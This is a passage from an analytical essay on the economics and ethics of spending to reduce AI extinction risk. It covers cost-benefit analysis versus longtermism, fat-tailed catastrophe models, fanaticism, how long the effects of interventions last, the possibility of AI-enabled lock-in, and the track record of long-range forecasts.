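Shulman and Thornley use this result to argue that governments should base policy on cost-benefit analysis rather than longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main moral consideration. If the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that believed this might pay scientists to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or keep colonies sealed underground to rebuild civilisation. It would have to raise taxes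 and cut pensions and medical care, so voters would remove it from office.

They also argue that a longtermist policy would reduce existential risk only slightly more than one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each new measure has less risk left to reduce. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading widely and then a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but halving the second after the first removes only 0.25. For measures that mostly benefit later generations, such as refuges, they would let governments spend as much as citizens are willing to give. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

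This is a sensible compromise for a democracy, but longtermists give up more than it may seem. At ρ = 0 and with a million years ahead, reducing the risk by a further 0.01 percentage points is worth 100 years of the world's present welfare. A policy that achieves nearly all of the possible risk reduction can therefore still fall far short of what an undiscounted calculation would require.

### How much safety does the money buy?

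The effectiveness term is mostly guesswork. Jones says only that a value of at least 0.01 seems plausible, but his baseline solution uses 0.275. The shape of his curve also matters. In his baseline, spending $400 billion, about 1.3% of a year's American GDP, would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect more than twenty times that effect from the same sum, although most of their package targets pandemics. If money worked equally well against a 1% risk from AI, the corrected equation would imply spending about 1.3% of GDP a year, close to the 1% that Jones treats as a minimum in most cases.

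In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari asks what the spending would consist of. In the pandemic, the deaths and the cost of closing businesses were both clear. Most proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how fast companies develop AI, so a planner can't choose the safety budget separately from the pace of development. A slower launch also means lost benefits, which a research budget doesn't include. Lashkari also questions the surveys behind the risk estimates, because the wording of questions can affect the answers, and notes that some disasters, such as an extreme concentration of power, could happen without killing anyone.

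Lashkari suggests that a planner who doesn't trust any single probability could judge each policy by the worst estimate in a plausible range. This supports more spending if only the level of risk is uncertain. But if the range includes the possibility that safety work achieves nothing, the worst case for every budget is that the money is wasted, so the planner spends nothing. A better response to that uncertainty is to learn what works, and Lashkari also wants the model to include learning. A government could fund several kinds of safety work on a modest scale and expand the ones that succeed.

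Chevalier doubts that societies value preventing extinction as highly as the sum of individual lives implies, and tests this against spending on asteroid defense. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion, on a generous count, on finding and deflecting asteroids. She guesses that this halved the risk of an impact that would destroy all or a large part of the country, a reduction of about 1 in 80,000 over ten years. The cost is then about $0.75 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone ten years from now. At $0.75 million a life, even without discounting, the $400 billion package would have to lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

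Low spending on asteroids may mean that people care less about extinction than economists assume, but Chevalier also suggests that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge and that countries can rely on each other's efforts. Reliance on other countries seems the more likely explanation, because only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. In that case, the $0.75 million reflects how governments behave and is a poor guide to what safety is worth.

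### What the world spends on AI safety

The best count of charitable funding comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the funding platform Manifund. The expected grants it lists for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, up from roughly $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and many of the figures are estimates.

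Spending inside AI companies is harder to measure. Anthropic's stock-market filing does not disclose its safety spending, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, but the company has said that safety received 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the sample week was typical, Anthropic spent around $700 million a year on computing for safety, not counting salaries.

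Together these come to about $2.5 billion, or 0.008% of American GDP. Governments and other companies add to that, but even four times as much would be only 0.03%. Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* reports a McKinsey estimate of this year's investment in AI infrastructure and models, which is about 300 times the $2.5 billion.

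Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of GDP, or $310 billion a year. In a 2025 talk, Jones called $100 billion straightforward to justify. The package that Shulman and Thornley costed includes much less for AI safety and governance, up to $10 billion over a decade. Charitable funders alone are already spending at a higher rate.

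A planner can test whether to spend more without knowing the ideal total. Doubling this year's charitable funding and keeping it at that level for ten years would cost an extra $18 billion. If the remaining lives of 340 million Americans are worth $6.8 million each after ageing and discounting, the money would be well spent as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 130,000, which is less than a thousandth of a 1% risk. At Chevalier's value of $0.75 million per life, it would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 14,000.

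## Extreme outcomes and very small probabilities

The spending calculations above used a definite probability of catastrophe and a finite value for what it would destroy. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that economists can't determine either number for some dangers. He proved that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite at any ordinary discount rate, a result he called the dismal theorem.

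### How an expected loss becomes infinite

Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known average but an unknown spread. People can estimate the spread only from past observations, which include few or no extreme events. Once they allow for every spread that the data leave possible, the bell curve becomes a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse. With ten observations and no other information, the chance of a result at least six standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 15,000. If the spread were known, it would be 1 in a billion. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.

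The second step is that, if γ is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At γ = 2, welfare is ū − 1/c, so each further halving of consumption roughly doubles the total loss. The next table uses invented probabilities. In the thin-tailed case, each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. In the fat-tailed case, the chance of n halvings is 1% divided by n⁴. One unit of welfare is the amount people lose when their consumption halves once from $40,000 a year.

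| Halvings | Consumption left | Thin tail: chance | Thin tail: expected loss | Fat tail: chance | Fat tail: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 5 | $1,250 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1 in 62,500 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | $39 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.00000001 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| 20 | 4 cents | 1 in 10²¹ | almost 0 | 1 in 16 million | 0.07 |
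| 30 | 0.004 cents | 1 in 10³¹ | almost 0 | 1 in 81 million | 13 |

With the fat tail, the expected loss shrinks at first and then grows forever, because the damage doubles faster than the probability falls. Discounting doesn't prevent this growth. At ρ = 3%, welfare 200 years from now has only 0.25% of its full weight, but this reduces every row by the same factor, and about a dozen more halvings offset it. Weitzman therefore suggested that the debate over discount rates might matter less than the question of how bad a disaster could get.

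### The replies

The lower rows of the table also show what is wrong with the result, since nobody can live on four cents a year, let alone on that amount halved ten more times. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. A planner with this kind of utility function would pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

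Nordhaus also argues that the theorem needs special conditions, because the tail has to be fat relative to γ. In his simplified version, where the tail follows a power law in consumption itself, the value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite only if γ exceeds the tail's exponent by more than 1. He estimated the exponent from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, γ would have to be above 4 for the value to be infinite.

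That evidence is weaker than it looks. The lowest estimates come from the very worst declines, and the most extreme of these all come from Liberia, where output per person fell by 89% between 1984 and 1994. Liberia had neighbours and trading partners that did not collapse, and national disasters provide little evidence about a global one. This was Weitzman's original point about limited data.

Nordhaus's remarks about policy are a stronger objection to the theorem, which describes an expected loss but does not include policy. If nothing people do can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are the same under every option and don't affect which option is better, however large the loss.

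Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts the fat tail but limits how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. He compares two distributions for warming this century that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% in the fat-tailed one. With γ = 2 and no limit, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times today's in the thin-tailed case and infinite in the fat-tailed case. If that value stops rising at 15°C of warming, it is 13 times today's in the thin-tailed case and 17 times in the fat-tailed case. If it stops rising at 5°C, the multiples are about 10 and 8, so the thin tail justifies more spending. This is because the thin-tailed distribution has more probability in the range of serious but not extreme warming, which matters most when the limit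 is low.

Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, also attributes the problem to the utility function. A more general family of functions keeps expected welfare finite under fat tails, but choosing among them requires a judgment about how bad a catastrophe is, which cannot be derived mathematically.

### What is left after the cap

Weitzman had capped the loss himself, by giving survival a finite value. Let S be that value in years of consumption, and let p be the probability of a catastrophe that ends everything. At γ = 2, the share of one year's consumption worth paying to remove the risk is

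pS/(1 + pS)

With p = 0.5% and S = 100, roughly the usual value of a statistical life, the share is 33%. Weitzman thought the value of civilisation should be much higher, and with S = 1,000 the share rises to 83%.

Applying the same cap to the invented distributions above gives the share of a year's consumption that people should pay to remove the whole risk:

| Value of survival, in years of consumption | Thin tail | Fat tail |
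|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 1.4% | 36% |
| No cap | 1.4% | everything |

The shape of the tail hardly matters here unless the value placed on a life is very high, and then the answer depends almost entirely on a number nobody knows. Weitzman anticipated this, and warned that replacing infinity with an arbitrary large number does not make a calculation reliable. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form (Weitzman 2011). The practical advice holds even without the theorem. An analyst who leaves out the worst few per cent of outcomes may miss most of the expected damage, and research on those outcomes can be worth more than a better estimate of the likely ones.

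### Extinction is not extreme poverty

Extinction should not be treated as a case of extremely low consumption. In the version of Jones's model with γ = 2 and a ceiling of 7, a year of life today is worth 6 units, but at 1% of today's consumption it would be worth 7 − 100 = −93. The formula therefore ranks the end of humanity far above survival in poverty. It also gives life a negative value below about $5,700 a year, and billions of people now live on less than that. The formula shouldn't be trusted at such low levels of consumption. Possible destitution also lowers the discount rate r, while possible extinction raises it.

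Extinction destroys all the welfare that would have followed, so S is the value of the future, which again depends on the discount rate. With constant population and consumption, and a year of life worth six years of consumption, S is 200 at ρ = 3% and 600 at ρ = 1%. If ρ is zero and humanity would otherwise last a million years, S is 6 million. On the impersonal view, removing a 0.5% risk of extinction is then worth 50%, 75% or more than 99.99% of one year's consumption, respectively. Weitzman's claim that discounting is secondary holds for unlimited losses of consumption, but when the loss is the future itself, ρ determines how high the cap is.

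### Several catastrophes at once

Even when losses are finite, a government can choose the wrong projects if it evaluates each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two disasters that will each halve consumption at a known future date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. At γ = 2 and with no discounting, people would pay up to 40% to prevent one while the other still threatens, so each project looks worthwhile on its own. Yet total welfare is highest if the government prevents only one disaster (−4.62, compared with −4.73 if it prevents both and −5 if it prevents neither). Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so a second payment reduces their welfare more. The second project also brings a smaller benefit because averting the first disaster has already raised future consumption.

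In their general model, disasters strike at random and can recur. If people would give up at most a share w of consumption for ever to avert a catastrophe, and averting it costs a share τ, the benefit and cost in welfare terms are

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. Benefits add, while costs multiply. In one of their examples, the first catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and the other two each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25:

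| Catastrophes averted | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The first | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The second and third | 1.41 |

The first is the best single choice, but it isn't part of the best set, so a government that dealt with the worst danger first and then moved down the list would choose the wrong set. The usual test works if γ is 1, or if all the projects together are small.

Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven dangers, with rough inputs and ρ = 2%. At γ = 2, a government should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At γ = 4, it should add the climate catastrophe to that list and remove bioterrorism and storms. It should avert all seven only if both ρ and γ are low.

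This correction is modest for AI safety. If a government had already averted all seven, a further project would need benefits of about 1.5 times its cost at γ = 2, or 5.4 times at γ = 4, rather than benefits just above its cost. Shulman and Thornley's package would meet either requirement, since its benefits are more than 20 times its cost on their preferred assumptions.

Extinction risks also interact in the opposite direction. If two independent dangers each have a 20% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving both is 64%. Removing one raises that chance by 16 percentage points, and removing the other then raises it by 20. Protection against one danger is worth more when people have dealt with the others, provided they can still afford it.

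### Tiny chances of enormous value

A planner who maximises expected value multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. Even a tiny probability can therefore matter if the possible value is large enough. With today's population and ρ = 1%, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth less than one year of one person's life. With ρ = 0 and a million years ahead, it is worth about 8,000 years of life, and with Bostrom's numbers for settled galaxies it would be worth vastly more. A constant positive discount rate removes most such cases, but it doesn't help when the promised value would arrive soon, as when a stranger promises a trillion happy lives within a week in return for your wallet.

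The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to escape this reasoning. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with a 99.9% chance of working, then for one for 100 years with 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. But after 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. The person will almost certainly die that night.

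Any way of ranking such gambles has one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and gives up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of something enormous.
- It is timid, and at some point refuses a very slight increase in risk however much there is to gain.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A planner who maximizes expected value with no upper limit is reckless, and will give up a near-certain good outcome for a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one. Putting a ceiling on total value makes the planner timid, unwilling to take a small extra risk even for a much longer life. If a million years of life is worth 99.95% of the ceiling, a longer life can add at most 0.05%, so it could never justify an extra 0.1% risk of losing the million years.

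Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless answer, which philosophers call fanaticism, by arguing that the alternatives are worse. If total value has a ceiling, then the better the ancient Egyptians' lives were, the closer the world already is to that ceiling and the less an extra billion lives adds. The risks worth taking today would then depend on how good those ancient lives were. Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism but is very unsure about such distant lives can be forced to prefer the long shot, even though they know they would switch to the safe option whatever they learned about those lives.

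These are real problems, but recklessness also has problems beyond the devil's bargain. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post, outlines a proof by Vann McGee that someone whose utility has no upper limit can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose. The proof needs infinitely many possible states of the world, so no one could set up these bets in practice, but it still weakens the case that maximizing unlimited expected value is the only consistent policy.

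### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton proposes treating any probability below some threshold as zero, an idea that goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. The Comte de Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton puts it at around 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under Buffon's threshold, a person playing the devil's game would accept the first 9,205 trades and refuse the next, even though it is no different in kind.

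Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also creates practical problems. A planner can push almost any outcome below the threshold by describing it in enough detail, since a 5% risk of catastrophe is made up of many specific catastrophes that are each very unlikely. Small risks add up. A company that ignores a 1-in-20,000 chance of disaster on each of 1,000 independent occasions has accepted a total chance of almost 5%. And a planner who treats a small risk as exactly zero has no reason to remove it, even when doing so would require no sacrifice.

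Grouping similar outcomes and judging whole policies instead of single acts would deal with much of this. But someone has to choose the groups, and that choice can decide the result. A threshold below which probabilities are ignored is best understood as a rule against being persuaded to act by claims about extreme but very improbable outcomes. Monton's very low threshold would do little harm when used this way, but Buffon's higher one would rule out a good deal of sensible safety engineering.

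### Is AI risk such a case?

Many experts estimate the total risk from AI at around several per cent, which is not tiny. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists officially call anything below 5% "extremely unlikely", and that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in a given year, fall in that range. The AI estimates are open to dispute, but no plausible threshold would let a planner treat a 5% risk as zero. At that risk, the corrected version of Jones's equation supports large spending for the sake of people alive today, so the case does not depend on a vast future.

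One person can reduce the risk of extinction only by a tiny amount. Suppose that $100 billion of safety work would lower the risk by one percentage point, and that 10 million people each give $10,000 toward it. Each gift lowers the risk by one in a billion on average. Under Buffon's threshold, every donor should ignore their own effect, but if they all did, the whole reduction in risk would be lost. With 8.2 billion people alive, each gift would save about eight of them in expectation. The same money would save about three people through the malaria charity that Lloyd describes.

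The next table gives the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would make the $10,000 do more good than the malaria charity, counting 60 years of life for each child saved and keeping the world's population constant:

| Who counts | Smallest worthwhile reduction |
|---|---|
| People alive today, ρ = 0 | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| Everyone, ρ = 1% | 1 in 6 billion |
| Everyone, ρ = 0, a million years ahead | 1 in 48 trillion |

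A gift that lowers the risk by one in a billion passes in every row. If the $100 billion cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the gift would narrowly fail in the first row and pass in the others. If it cut the risk by a thousandth of a point, the gift would pass only in the last row, and the donor would be relying on an undiscounted future to make up for an effect of one in a trillion.

Nobody can measure an effect that small directly. For the illustrative gift, the one-in-a-billion figure is a share of a larger effect, so evidence about the whole programme can support or refute it. A donor who backs a lone project because of a guessed one-in-a-trillion chance has no such evidence to test the guess, and a slightly different guess could imply that the project is worthless or harmful.

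## Do effects on the far future last, and can they be forecast?

The enormous values at ρ = 0 come from welfare thousands or millions of years away. That welfare counts in an act's favor only if the act's effects last that long, and people can aim for it only if they can predict those effects. Tarsney (2023) built a model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* to test how long an effect has to last.

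### A model of fading effects

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a donation to a public health charity, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life in the near future. The other is a grant that would slightly raise the chance that a civilisation will still exist in a thousand years. He counts only the grant's benefits after that date.

Later events could cancel the difference the grant makes. If humanity survives because of it, another catastrophe may destroy humanity anyway. If humanity dies out, another intelligent species may evolve on Earth or arrive from space and take its place. Suppose such events happen at a steady yearly rate h, which here covers replacement as well as extinction. The grant is then worth

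Δp · ∫₀ᵀ [a + b · n(t)] · e^(−ht) dt

Here t counts years from the thousand-year mark, and Δp is the increase in the chance that a civilisation exists at that point. The yearly value of life on Earth is a, the yearly value of each settled star system is b, and n(t) is the number of settled systems. T is the date after which no life is possible.

The factor e^(−ht) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the difference an act makes by time t, so h shrinks later benefits and adds to ρ, as a constant extinction hazard does. Unlike ρ, which is a moral judgment, h is a fact about the world that varies from one act to another. A law that the next parliament will probably repeal has a high h, even for someone who gives later welfare full weight.

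Tarsney chooses cautious inputs. He assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, the risk would fall by one percentage point, and that the grant buys its share of that work. Δp is therefore 2 in 100 trillion. He also assumes that Earth supports 6 billion people, that each settled star supports 300 million, and that settlers spread outward at a tenth of the speed of light. The table gives the grant's value as a multiple of the health charity's.

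| Yearly chance that something cancels the effect | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The grant is better than the charity if h is below about 1 in 7,400 a year with space settlement, or about 1 in 83 million a year without it. Both cutoffs follow from the formula, but the paper's value of 10^57 for the case where nothing ever cancels the effect does not. It should be about 2 × 10^34. On the same inputs, the charity would be better if ρ were above roughly 0.013% a year, even if the grant's effect lasted until the stars burned out.

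The comparison depends heavily on the inputs. If $100 billion of safety work lowers extinction risk by one percentage point, as assumed in earlier examples, Δp for a $1 million grant would be one in 10 million. If that whole gain still remained after a thousand years, the grant would outperform the charity at any h below 6% a year, even if nobody ever left Earth. At ρ = 1%, however, benefits that start in a thousand years are worth almost nothing, so the case for the grant would have to rest on its benefits to people before then.

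Tarsney also averages over uncertain inputs. He gives space settlement a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. If it happens, he assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to h being one in a million or less, and 1 in a million to each star supporting 10^25 simulated lives. The grant's expected value is then at least 160 billion times the charity's. But nearly all of that value comes from a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a trillion, and even if they hold, the grant has only a 2-in-100-trillion chance of making the difference. The probability that the assumptions hold and the grant makes the difference is far below even Monton's threshold for ignoring small chances. Tarsney concludes that the long-term option is still better for people who maximise expected value, but that choosing it may mean betting on minuscule probabilities. If Δp is one in 10 million and each favourable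 assumption is more likely than not, he thinks the bet might instead depend on chances of around 1 in 100 million.

### What could make an effect last

Extinction is the clearest case of a lasting difference, because an extinct species does not come back. The main doubt is whether something else would replace it. Tarsney thinks replacements arise at most once in a million years, but published estimates of how often intelligent life arises in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Survival may also be less permanent than extinction, since people who escape one danger can die from the next, as in Thorstad's model.

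Another objection is that civilisation might last but its quality might not. If societies drift between good and terrible institutions for millions of years, the average value of survival could be close to zero. Tarsney replies that this would require the good and bad periods to balance almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. This is a fair answer to the claim that survival is worth nothing, but it doesn't show whether the average is good or bad.

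Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could also make values and institutions last, an outcome known as lock-in. Human institutions change because their members die, successors reinterpret the rules and rivals overthrow the institutions. An institution run by AI systems could keep many copies of a detailed statement of its goals and correct any errors in the copies. It could also preserve the original systems and use them to check that later ones understood the goals the same way. They think that with unchallenged economic and military power, it could pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

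They argue that lock-in would be technically possible, which is a weaker claim than that it will happen. Developers would first have to make AI systems reliably follow a chosen goal. One group or alliance would have to end all serious competition. Its leaders would also have to want permanence, although they might prefer to stay free to change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, in an earlier Cold Takes blog post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case for this century's importance and called his treatment of it hand-wavy.

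Without lock-in, the effects of reforms probably fade much faster than the effects of preventing extinction. Tarsney notes that later people can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. But even a small chance of lock-in can greatly increase a reform's expected duration. Suppose a reform has a 99% chance of facing a 1% yearly risk of reversal, and a 1% chance of being locked in, which lowers that yearly risk to one in a million. At ρ = 0, its expected duration is about 10,100 years, nearly all of it from the lock-in case. At ρ = 0.1%, the discounted duration is 100 years, and lock-in accounts for a tenth of it.

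### The record of long-range forecasts

Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy. Even forecasts over ten years or more are hard to score, because many are vague and give no probabilities. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1980 prediction that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but the prediction had no stated margin of error, so there is no way to decide whether it was right.

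The best test so far covers 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and changes to national borders. The researchers picked these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

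They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The benchmark below assigns every case the frequency later observed, which no forecaster could have known.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
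| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that did not. This is evidence of foresight, but all the events that happened were in just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Specialists in borders and secession did no better than anyone else, and accuracy on those questions fell 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast as it did on nuclear questions.

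The study is even less informative about catastrophes. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the probability of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no such attack came, but one outcome cannot show which group judged the risk correctly. Tetlock and colleagues also found that many people raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. Because small yearly risks add up, this error could matter a great deal for estimates of extinction risk.

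### Specialists, forecasters and AI

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on short-range questions) about the chance of catastrophe. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

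By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
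| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The rest of the results don't support concluding that the AI specialists are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the experts made the larger errors on two climate technologies, where both groups expected too much progress. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk.

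Discussion doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who already disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers recruited people for their opposing views, so these figures don't represent typical opinion.

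Recent estimates are often higher, but they measure different things. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack could cause that much. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports another recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a view they could hold at almost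 any of these probabilities.

Experts and superforecasters no longer differ much on AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked both groups when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Together, the experts' two medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

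The panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with results. In April and May 2026, experts expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that two individual forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

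This record is a good reason to expect faster AI progress than the panels' median answers imply, because the errors on AI have mostly been underestimates. It is a much weaker reason to raise estimates of extinction risk, which also depend on whether people can control the systems. The disagreement doesn't justify planning around the lower estimate alone. Giving the sceptics 90% of the weight and the concerned group 10% still produces an average risk of about 2.1%. Giving the concerned group more than about a quarter of the weight would push the average above 4.9%, the cutoff in Jones's launch model at γ = 2 without medical gains.

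The dispute about risk can matter more than a dispute about discounting. A safety measure that removes a fixed share of the danger is worth 167 times as much if the risk is 20% as it is if the risk is 0.12%. Lowering ρ from 3% to 1% makes a much smaller difference. Lowering ρ to zero can matter far more than the difference in risk, but only if the measure's effect lasts.

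## Acting when the long-run effect could be good or bad

Most of the calculations so far assume that safety work either lowers the risk of catastrophe or does nothing. But it could also raise the risk, which puts in doubt whether its expected effect is good or bad. Philosophers call someone "clueless" if that person has no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's total long-run effects are better or worse than those of its alternative.

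### Unforeseeable effects

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nearly everyone is in this position nearly all the time, because even small acts change which people come to exist. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old woman across a road. This changes when she and the helper reach each later point on their walks, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, does different things and has different descendants. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, the foreseeable consequences of an act are only a tiny part of the total. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the consequences of acts determine whether they are right.

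Some deliberate effects fade, as in Tarsney's model, but these side effects multiply with each generation. The good and bad ones also don't actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. That could easily outweigh the good of helping someone across a road.

Greaves replies that the side effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two possibilities should therefore get equal probability, so the decision depends only on the foreseeable benefit.

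This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and its unrestricted version leads to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if each colour is a separate possibility. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right, since doctors and scientists rely on one whenever they interpret a trial without favouring a result in advance. Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly concludes that nobody can prove the principle independently, but that practical reasoning is impossible without it. This answer seems good enough in the old woman's case, because the two stories about the dictator are symmetrical.

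### Weighty reasons on both sides

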